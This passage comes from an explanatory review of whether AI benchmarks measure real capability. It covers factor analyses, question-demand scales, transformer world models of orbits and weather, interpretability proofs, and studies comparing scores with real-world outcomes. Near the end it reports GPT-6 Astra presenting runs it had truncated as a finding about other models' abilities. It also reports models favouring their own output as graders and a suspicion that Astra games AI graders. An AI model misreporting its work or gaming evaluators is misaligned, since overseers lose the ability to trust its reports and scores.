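Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory, because it disappeared in a new "structured capabilities" model. The three largest factors in that model accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns interprets them as simple tasks such as counting, tasks that need some understanding of meaning, and tasks with several steps. Unlike the standard analysis, this one took account of each AI model's size and put the scores on a logistic scale, which stretches differences near the top and bottom. When Kearns kept the logistic scale but left out size, the factors were nearly the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The general factor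 therefore seems to have disappeared mainly because of the change of scale.

Statistical measures that reward a good fit and penalise complexity did favour including size. Kearns also used the factors to predict results on tasks left out of the analysis. These predictions were more accurate than a rival method's on 12 of 19 tasks and had a smaller average error (1.16 against 1.47), but about 70% of that advantage came from a single task, and the difference was not statistically significant.

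Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities and test whether models fit it. Kearns rejects this and argues that people have no scaling laws and do not memorise exams from the internet. He would instead derive a list of abilities from the models' own scores. That approach avoids assumptions about human minds, but someone must then name the factors by looking at the tasks.

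### Release dates and economic benchmarks

Companies seldom publish the size of their best models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. The scores came from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. It had enough results on twelve benchmarks for 421 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. The main analysis uses only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

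The first factor carried 74.5% of the common variance, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor (R² = 0.505). Much of the difference between models released a year apart therefore reflects their release dates. When Zhu removed the part of every score that followed the date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. This change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Release date also reflects real progress, because newer models are better trained.

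Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work, such as serving a bank's customers or operating a computer with typed commands. Zhu asked whether they measure anything the academic benchmarks don't, and set the rules for two tests in advance.

The structural test was whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu had chosen to count a factor only if it accounts for more variation than would normally turn up in random numbers. A second factor needed a value of 1.57 but reached 0.91, so only the general factor counted, and the economic benchmarks failed the test.

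The predictive test leaves out one economic benchmark and predicts its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the other scores accounted for 77.1% of the variation. Three factors accounted for 80.8%, a small improvement that was unlikely to be due to chance. So the scores contained some information that a single number missed, even though the structural test had found only one factor. The first of the three factors accounted for only 11% on its own, so a factor with most of the common variance can still be a poor predictor.

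Zhu concludes that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid should say which test it passed. This is good advice, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. With 96 rows of data, the structural test can detect only a large effect, while the predictive test can detect a small one. Three factors also improved the predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the predictive test doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special. When predicting an economic benchmark, Zhu left the other three in the data, and they could have supplied the useful information. The improvement appeared with linear formulas, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

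### Differences between models and parts of a model

Factor analysis of benchmark scores is based on differences between models, so it can't show that each model contains a general intelligence, even when one factor accounts for three quarters of the common variance.

Differences across a group can be a poor guide to how any one member works. Skilled typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy are correlated across a group of typists, but each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Similarly, models that are better at mathematics may also be better at law because their developers had more data and more computers. The correlation alone gives a developer no reason to expect that extra training in mathematics will improve a model's legal answers.

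Factor analysis also misses any ability that all the models have to the same degree. If every model in a study reads English equally well, reading causes no differences in the scores and produces no factor, although each model would fail every question without it.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a general factor can appear where there is no general ability. Models might have 100 small, unrelated skills to varying degrees, with each benchmark drawing on a random 50 of them. Any two benchmarks would then share about 25 skills, half of what each one uses, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. An analyst would report a general factor that accounts for half the variation in every benchmark. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made essentially this argument against Spearman in 1916. Larger and newer models probably do have more of the many things that benchmarks draw on, and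 the published correlations fit this explanation about as well as they fit a single ability.

The number of factors also varies between studies, which would be odd if the factors were actual parts of the models. Zhu lists earlier studies that found one general factor in 591 models, three factors in 29 models and eight in 60 models. These studies used different benchmarks and different rules for how many factors to keep. Kearns kept five factors, and Zhu's rule kept one.

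Factors can still be useful for prediction. As Zhu's figures show, a customer who knows a new model's scores on ten benchmarks can make a decent guess about its score on an eleventh, without needing to know what the factor is. The guess depends on the new model resembling the ones in the study. If its developer had trained it heavily on questions like those in the ten benchmarks, the guess would be too high. Even a good guess doesn't show that the factor causes the scores in Borsboom's sense, and Kearns says that an analysis of this kind gives no basis for causal claims.

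### Rating the questions

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the dependence on a group of models by describing the questions instead. It defines 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with worked examples at every level. For example, in a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves her marble in a basket and goes away, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

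GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales. Five people rated a sample and resolved their disagreements, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right, so abilities and demands are in the same units. Adding a sixteenth model wouldn't change the abilities of the other 15, as it could in factor analysis or item response theory.

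The ratings help explain some puzzling scores. One of the models, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, got 90.5% on the school arithmetic of GSM8K but 13.3% on a set of hard Olympiad problems. These scores seem to conflict about how well it reasons. But its abilities were 4.5 on the quantitative scale and 4.3 on the logical scale, well above the levels of 2 and 1 that a typical GSM8K question demands, while the Olympiad problems demand about 4 and sometimes 5. The model also got only 59.1% on GPQA, a graduate science test, though it got 61.8% on a second, easier set of Olympiad problems that demands more reasoning than GPQA does. GPQA, however, also demands a good deal of scientific knowledge.

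Zhou and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Nature* in April, under the same title. It adds a test of the benchmarks. To pass, a benchmark must cover a wide range of levels on the abilities it claims to measure and require little of any other ability. None of the 20 benchmarks did both. For example, the questions in a collection of civil service exams that is supposed to test logical reasoning varied more in how much knowledge of the applied and social sciences they required than in how much logical reasoning they required. The standard is strict, since almost any question in words requires some reading, but the test does show why an average score on such a benchmark is hard to interpret.

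The more important test is whether the ratings predict success on questions that a model has not yet answered. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict this from the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They then paired questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, and measured how often the program had given the first a higher chance of success. A program given only the model's average accuracy would rank these pairs correctly half the time.

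| Questions to predict | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| New questions from the same tasks | 84% |
| Questions from tasks left out of the training | 81% |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of the training | 75% |

Both versions report these figures, which are averages weighted toward the more accurate models. A much larger program, a Llama model trained on the question text, also reached 84% on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new tasks, and its accuracy dropped considerably more than that of the ratings on new benchmarks. The predicted percentages were also close to the actual ones, with an average error of about 4 points on new benchmarks.

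This is the strongest evidence so far that a description of ability can carry over from one benchmark to another. But according to the 2025 version, the drop from 84% to 75% came mainly from the reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Those models lost 5 to 11 points, while the others lost 1 to 6. Nearly all the leading models are now reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to gaps in the combinations of demands that the training questions covered, and to a shortage of questions hard enough for strong models to fail. They expect to have to extend the scales upward. Estimates of ability above 5 already depend on an assumption, because the curve used for each estimate is made to approach zero success at level 20, where there are no questions.

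Zhou and colleagues also say that their profiles explain success and failure causally. They argue that the Qwen model's GSM8K score would hardly change if its quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3, but would drop sharply if it fell to 1. That is a reasonable prediction, but they did not test it by lowering the ability. The figure of 4.5 summarizes which questions the model got right, so saying that the model failed a level-5 question because its ability is only 4.5 comes close to saying that it usually fails questions of that kind. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues contrast their profiles with factor analysis and make a good case that the profiles are easier to interpret and don't depend on which other models are in the study. But to show that quantitative reasoning is a cause, someone would have to weaken it inside the model without changing the other abilities,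 and see whether the scores change as the profile predicts.

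## Opaque models tested where the right theory is known

When a language model answers a benchmark question correctly, researchers seldom know what a full explanation of its success would look like, but they do for models of some physical systems. For example, researchers who train a network to predict a planet's path can score its predictions and also check whether it uses Newton's laws to make them.

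### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Each had a star and up to ten planets. The network received only the positions of these bodies at regular intervals and had to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

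The model predicted planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves each planet where it was when predicting one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps.

According to Newton, the force between a star and a planet is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Anyone who knows the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, together called the state, can calculate where the planet will go next. They can also calculate other things, such as how hard the star pulls on it. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should easily learn other quantities that depend on the state.

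Their inductive bias probe tests how a network generalises from a few examples. They created 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples whose answers were a simple function of the state. For each task they fine-tuned a copy of the network, training it further on those examples, and then collected its answers for other orbits. If the network relied on the state, orbits in similar states should have received similar answers. Often they didn't, and orbits in very different states received similar ones.

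Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could work out the force from the positions alone. They therefore included the true force at two moments on each test orbit, so only the effect of distance remained to be worked out. To describe the network's answers, they used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of the answers, and three of these formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), did not contain the distance.

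Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. A simpler reading is that no short formula fit its answers well, so the symbolic regression program found a different poor fit each time. Either way, the answers did not follow Newton's law. As a control, the researchers gave the true state to a simple method that looks up the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that method's answers all five times, so the examples were sufficient for a learner that has the state. But the control did not have to extract the state from a list of positions, so it doesn't show where the network went wrong.

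The same researchers tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training data must have contained Newton's law many times. The test covered only five solar systems and is weak evidence about later models.

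Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict so well without the underlying theory. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places. But the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one, so the network had learned enough about the board for the task it was trained on.

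### What fine-tuning can destroy

Fine-tuning changes the network, so it may erase what the tester is looking for. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment without changing the network. They trained only a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to read off the force. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the range of the training data, its readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. A linear probe applied directly to the input positions reached 0.45, so the force was much easier to read from the network's internal values than from its inputs.

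Internò and colleagues also found a likely cause of the damage. The fine-tuning data included only stars with the Sun's mass, while the original training data had covered a wide range of masses. After fine-tuning, the network's internal values followed the planet's speed and distance less closely.

This is good evidence that Vafa and colleagues' test understated what the network contained. Their result still matters to people who fine-tune networks, because they may run into the same failure. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a supernova simulation, the networks Internò and colleagues tested predicted the explosion badly, and the probe's readings of the internal energy had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the answers from the new examples.

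But being able to read the force from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. For a given star and planet, the force depends only on where the planet is, so any network that represents positions accurately may contain values that vary with the force. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered was also only approximate, with a 1/r² term plus a remainder that is not in Newton's law. A stronger test would change the internal value that tracks the force and check whether the predicted orbit bends as it should, much as MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened and weakened the cyclones GraphCast predicted.

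### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Before Newton, Johannes Kepler had already found that planets move in ellipses. Someone who has watched a planet for long enough can fit an ellipse to its past positions and continue along the curve without knowing anything about forces. Newton's method needs only the last two positions:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + (Δt)² × acceleration

Here Δt is the time between positions, and the acceleration comes from the law of gravity. Suppose a planet follows a circle of radius 1 around a star at the origin, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. If it was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0), the formula gives its next position as (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

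In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simple orbits and varied how many past positions each model could use. They then measured, again with R², how well linear probes could recover the force and the shape of the ellipse from each model.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

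The network with 100 positions seems to have learned Kepler's method, and the one with two positions seems to have learned Newton's. The Kepler network also made more accurate forecasts. This makes sense because a small error in either of two positions spoils the estimate of the planet's velocity, whereas errors in 100 positions partly cancel out.

A network can therefore predict orbits accurately without learning Newton's law, though one trained on the same task can also come to represent the forces almost perfectly. Liu argues in a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, that when a network has only one task, many different internal models may do it equally well.

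A tester who knows both theories can devise a case where they predict different results. Suppose the planet gets a sudden push halfway through its orbit. It no longer follows its old ellipse, so a network that fits one curve to all 100 positions should mispredict its path for some time, while a network that uses only the last two positions should recover almost at once. Liu and colleagues expect force-based networks to cope better with unfamiliar situations in general, but they call this speculation.

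Liu and colleagues also found a more mundane reason for the earlier failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate symbol for each. The network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly (R² of 0.86). Such an inaccurate representation of position makes it hard to calculate a force that depends on distance. Even after Liu and colleagues fixed this problem, the network learned ellipses until they limited how many past positions it could use.

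Another option is to build some of the physics into the network. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, using networks that are given two pictures of a swinging pendulum and predict its next 20 seconds of motion. An ordinary network's typical error was 0.88 radians, or about 50 degrees. A network that calculated the motion from an energy function it had learned was off by 0.22 radians, or about 13 degrees. The second network had also received extra training on accelerations, so the equations may not account for all of the improvement. Across their experiments, which included planetary orbits, Christou and colleagues found that a better internal estimate of a physical quantity did not necessarily lead to better long forecasts, so a network's predicted orbits still need to be checked even if the force can be found inside it.

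### How meteorologists score neural forecasts

The atmosphere is a more demanding case, because meteorologists know its main equations but can solve them only approximately. Benchmarks such as WeatherBench 2 (Rasp and colleagues, 2024) compare neural and physics-based forecasts with a record of the actual weather on the same grid. For a single forecast, a standard measure is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error over the grid.

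Forecasters also run ensembles, sets of forecasts that differ slightly in order to show the range of possible outcomes. A standard measure for these is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where y is what happened, X and X′ are members drawn at random from the ensemble, and E means the average. Lower is better. If every member predicts 30°C and the temperature reaches 34°C, the score is 4. If half the members predict 30°C and half predict 34°C, it is 1.

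The choice of measure can affect which model appears better. Suppose a heatwave is equally likely to reach a city or miss it, so tomorrow will be either 40°C or 30°C. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict 35°C. If an evaluator looks only at days when the heatwave arrived, the network will seem to underestimate the temperature. On those days, a model that always predicts either 30°C or 40°C will look better whenever it happened to predict 40°C.

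Wessel, Spuler and colleagues make this objection in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026). They are responding to an April 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found physics-based models better at forecasting record-breaking extremes. Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead, using 2022 land temperatures. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's neural model WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25% lower than the ensemble version of the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were higher than every member of the IFS ensemble had predicted, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

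A standard statistical correction reduced the IFS's misses to between 9% and 16%, so much of that gap did not come from the physics. WeatherNext 2 still did better on the scores for extreme heat as a whole. The study covers only one year and one kind of extreme. It also counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any at that place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017, so the network may have learned from similar heat elsewhere.

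### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A good forecast score doesn't show whether a network has learned how air responds to forces and heat. Hakim and Masanam tested this in Pangu-Weather, a neural weather model, by making changes unlike anything in its training data. When they added steady heating in the tropics to an average atmosphere, the network produced the waves that theory predicts. When they disturbed the pressure pattern in still air, winds developed and came into balance with the pressure within hours. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts this work among the evidence that such networks learn some dynamics and do not just memorise patterns.

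Sun and colleagues then tested whether a network can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They trained versions of the neural model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This roughly excludes tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, because stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms.

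The two versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather. On 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, the control did fairly well, though it made the storms somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, the pressure typically stopped falling near 980 hectopascals, while in a Category 5 storm it falls below 970. If a storm was already stronger than anything in the training data when the forecast began, this version predicted that it would weaken. People on the coast relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a moderate storm, and they could not have learned of the problem from the global scores.

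When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the network forecast strong storms there much better than when they removed them everywhere, so it had learned something from the other oceans. Training on storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure but get their energy in a different way, did not help.

The researchers also checked a law that tropical cyclones approximately obey above the lowest layer of air:

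g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is the strength of gravity, Z the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed, and f a number that depends on latitude. The left side is the inward push from the difference in pressure. The right side combines the outward pull from the air's circular motion with the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, even the version trained on all the data produced forecasts that broke this balance. That version still forecast the storms' pressure fairly well, so a network can get one quantity nearly right while violating the law that connects it to another. Both versions had this problem, so it can't by itself explain why the other one failed. Only someone who knew the law would have thought to check the wind against the slope of a pressure surface.

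Newer networks do better on some of these physical checks. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested neural ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm locations better than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 that they could compare. Its peak winds were too weak, but stronger winds went with lower pressure almost as closely as they should, with a rank correlation of −0.83 against −0.88 in ECMWF's reference data. FGN's training had not directly rewarded getting this relationship right. The weak winds may come partly from the historical reconstruction used to train these networks, which also understates cyclone winds.

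Physics-based models have trouble with storm strength too. *TCBench* (2026) reports that most of the global models it tested, neural and physics-based, had little or no ability to forecast when a cyclone would rapidly intensify. The physics-based models use grids too coarse to show a storm's core in detail. A network trained for extreme events did better.

### Small networks that researchers can explain

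In the orbit and weather studies, scientists understand the physical system but not the network. But they have explained a few small networks through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out how a network computes its answers.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The network's task was equivalent to using a clock with 113 hours. It learned from some of the possible pairs of numbers and eventually got the others right too.

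By studying its weights and internal values, they worked out how. The network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers a and b using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w is the angle for one hour. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. On a 12-hour clock, the correct answer to 9 + 5 scores 1 and its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87. On a 113-hour clock, the neighbours would score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore adds up the scores from several clocks whose hands move at different speeds, so that a wrong answer close to the right one on one clock is far away on another.

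Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's computation. The network failed when they removed the clocks they had identified, but still worked when they removed everything else. Compared with a test score, this is much stronger evidence that the network adds by a general method and hasn't just memorised the answers. But anyone who only wants to know the network's accuracy can test it on every pair of numbers, since there are only 12,769.

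### From explanations to proofs

Exhaustive testing becomes impossible as problems grow. Suppose a network has to find the largest number in a list, where each entry is a whole number from 0 to 63. There are about 17 million possible lists of four numbers, and more than a billion billion lists of ten.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to avoid checking every list. They trained small transformers on this task, worked out how the models found the largest number, and used the explanation to write a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the weights. This minimum is certain, unlike the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on a random sample. A bad explanation only lowers the guaranteed accuracy or lengthens the calculation, so nobody has to trust the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations*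 (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to judge explanations.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu and colleagues studied networks that had learned how rearrangements of five objects combine, a task related to modular addition. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, whereas earlier explanations of such networks had given no useful guarantee.

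These methods have not worked on models anywhere near the size of those people use. Gross and colleagues' transformers had one layer and lacked some standard components. Even there, the explanation left small, patternless errors in the weights, and a proof has to allow for the case where they all add up in favor of the wrong answer. If there are 100 such errors of up to 0.1 each, their total would typically be no more than about 1 if their signs were random, but the proof has to allow for 10. With more layers, these allowances can grow until the proof guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what typically happens instead, which would be easier but no longer certain.

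For larger networks, researchers have explained only parts of the computation, such as how GraphCast represents cyclones. These partial explanations can help them decide what to test, but leave too much unexplained for a useful proof of accuracy. Such a proof also needs an exact definition of a correct answer. We can exactly define the largest number in a list, but not good advice on a difficult letter, so even a complete explanation of a language model would not be enough to prove that its advice is good.

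## Comparisons of scores with results in use

Nobody can prove that a language model's advice is good, but researchers can give people the advice, record what those people do with it, and check whether models with higher benchmark scores lead to better results. This tests the benchmark's predictive validity, which is how well its scores forecast an outcome of interest outside the test.

Researchers can establish whether benchmark scores predict results in use without explaining how the models work. They measure both and compare them. The employer in Cronbach and Meehl's example can do the same with the block-moving test, without a theory of dexterity.

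A score can forecast some things about an outcome and not others. Suppose four models score 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on a coding test, and customers accept 20%, 25%, 30% and 35% of their work. Anyone who expected customers to accept 80% of the best model's work would be badly disappointed. But the scores put the models in the right order, and a straight line fits the results:

acceptance = 0.5 × score − 5

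with both figures in percentage points. A customer could use the line to predict 40% acceptance for a model that scores 90%. The number 0.5 is the slope, the change in the outcome that goes with each extra point of score. If the slope were zero, the score would be useless for this purpose.

How well a test predicts an outcome can also differ from how well it measures the construct. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability without measuring it. An exam may measure medical knowledge well and still predict badly how patients fare, because patients need more from an adviser than knowledge. Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that benchmark scores rarely predict what models can do in the real world, but it doesn't quite follow, as the paper concludes, that most benchmarks lack construct validity.

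### Medical advice with a person in between

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford (2026) tested whether language models help members of the public with medical decisions. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of patients, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

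The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each had to consult a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no participant involved.

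| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Participant's final answer included one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of the people with a model, roughly the difference between 47% and 33%. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3% of the time on average. People using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

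The models had the necessary medical knowledge, so most of the gap came from their interaction with people. Part of the gap came from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed. Participants were also hardly better than chance at picking the right conditions from the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.21 per conversation and were right only 34% of the time. The models made mistakes too. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

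Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios they gave to users. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely unrelated to how well users did on the scenarios with the models' help. For some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the matching exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right.

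The researchers also replaced the participants with language models told to act as patients, a cheaper test that some developers use. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. With a slope of 0.33, if simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, real people would do only about 10 points better. For naming conditions, the slopes were close to zero or slightly negative. The simulated patients' choices also varied far too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never.

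These comparisons are between scenarios, so they test whether a score on a topic predicts how people will do on that topic. With only three models, the study can't show whether people would do better with a model with a higher overall score. The participants were also acting, whereas a real patient can describe a pain in more detail than a person reading about it, but may be too frightened to describe it well.

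All three models date from 2024, and later ones may ask better questions, which would address part of the problem. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but find it unclear whether their users will benefit. They also cite two studies in which doctors used AI. Radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system than without it, and physicians with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than those without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it, so a lack of medical training can't be the whole explanation.

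### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

On SWE-bench Verified, a bug fix only has to pass hidden tests. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the fix and decides whether to merge it into the program. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It hired four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in the benchmark. They reviewed solutions to 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The models were GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from 3.5 Sonnet to 4.5 Sonnet.

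On average, 56% of the models' solutions passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%. Some of the rejected solutions may still have been good, because the maintainers also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divides the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate is 24 percentage points.

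The adjustment adds some uncertainty. With only 47 human solutions, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the adjusted gap could be anywhere from about 18 to 30 points, which is still large.

The task was the same in both cases, so the gap comes mainly from the standard of success. Maintainers rejected some solutions because the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests don't check. They rejected others because they broke something else or didn't properly fix the bug, which the tests were supposed to detect. The scores also didn't reflect differences in code quality between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code was much worse.

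Some of the gap also arises because the models had only one attempt, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Scores also depend on the software around a model. METR took its solutions from the research group Epoch AI, whose page *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade of that software in February 2026, after which scores rose significantly.

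Benchmark makers can respond by measuring something closer to the outcome in use. In June 2026 the company Cognition published FrontierCode, which tests whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building its tasks and wrote the marking criteria for them. This should bring the benchmark's standards closer to those of maintainers, but maintainers writing criteria in advance can't anticipate everything they might object to when they see the code.

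### A tie on an index and a gap at work

Epoch AI also publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports how these two and four other models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

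People at Epoch marked the work by hand to produce the percentages. They used a list of requirements that they would also apply to an employee, as *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains in its account of the previous round. The tasks include designing charts and planning research projects. A model has to find the relevant background, use several tools and often judge what matters. The tasks and the standard of success therefore differ from those of most benchmarks, which tend to have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark.

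One of the failures in the earlier round would be hard to catch with an answer key. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about what the models could do.

No model met Epoch's employee standard on any task. A manager who wanted finished work would have had to reject or revise the output of both leading models, so the tie on the index was about right for that manager. The 17-point difference matters more to someone who wants a draft to improve, but a model that meets 82% of the requirements may not save more time than one that meets 65%, because the requirements it fails to meet may be the hard ones.

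Other tests that imitate paid work gave a different order. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2, though Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues also ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, but found it bad at software engineering. Customers might therefore choose different models depending on whether their work resembles Epoch's.

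The way people mark the work may also contribute. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects that Astra is especially good at producing what an AI grader will like, and reports that most of the user comments he collected on it were negative. Those comments are weak evidence, but the suspicion is easy to test. People and AI models could both mark the same work without knowing which model produced it. If he is right, Astra's marks should fall more than Fable's when people do the marking.

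Epoch's result is consistent with its index having predictive validity. An index could separate strong models from weak ones very well and still be a poor guide to which of the top two is better. Similarly, height is a great advantage in basketball, but it may predict little about which of two professionals is better, because both are tall.

### Scores that did forecast the outcome

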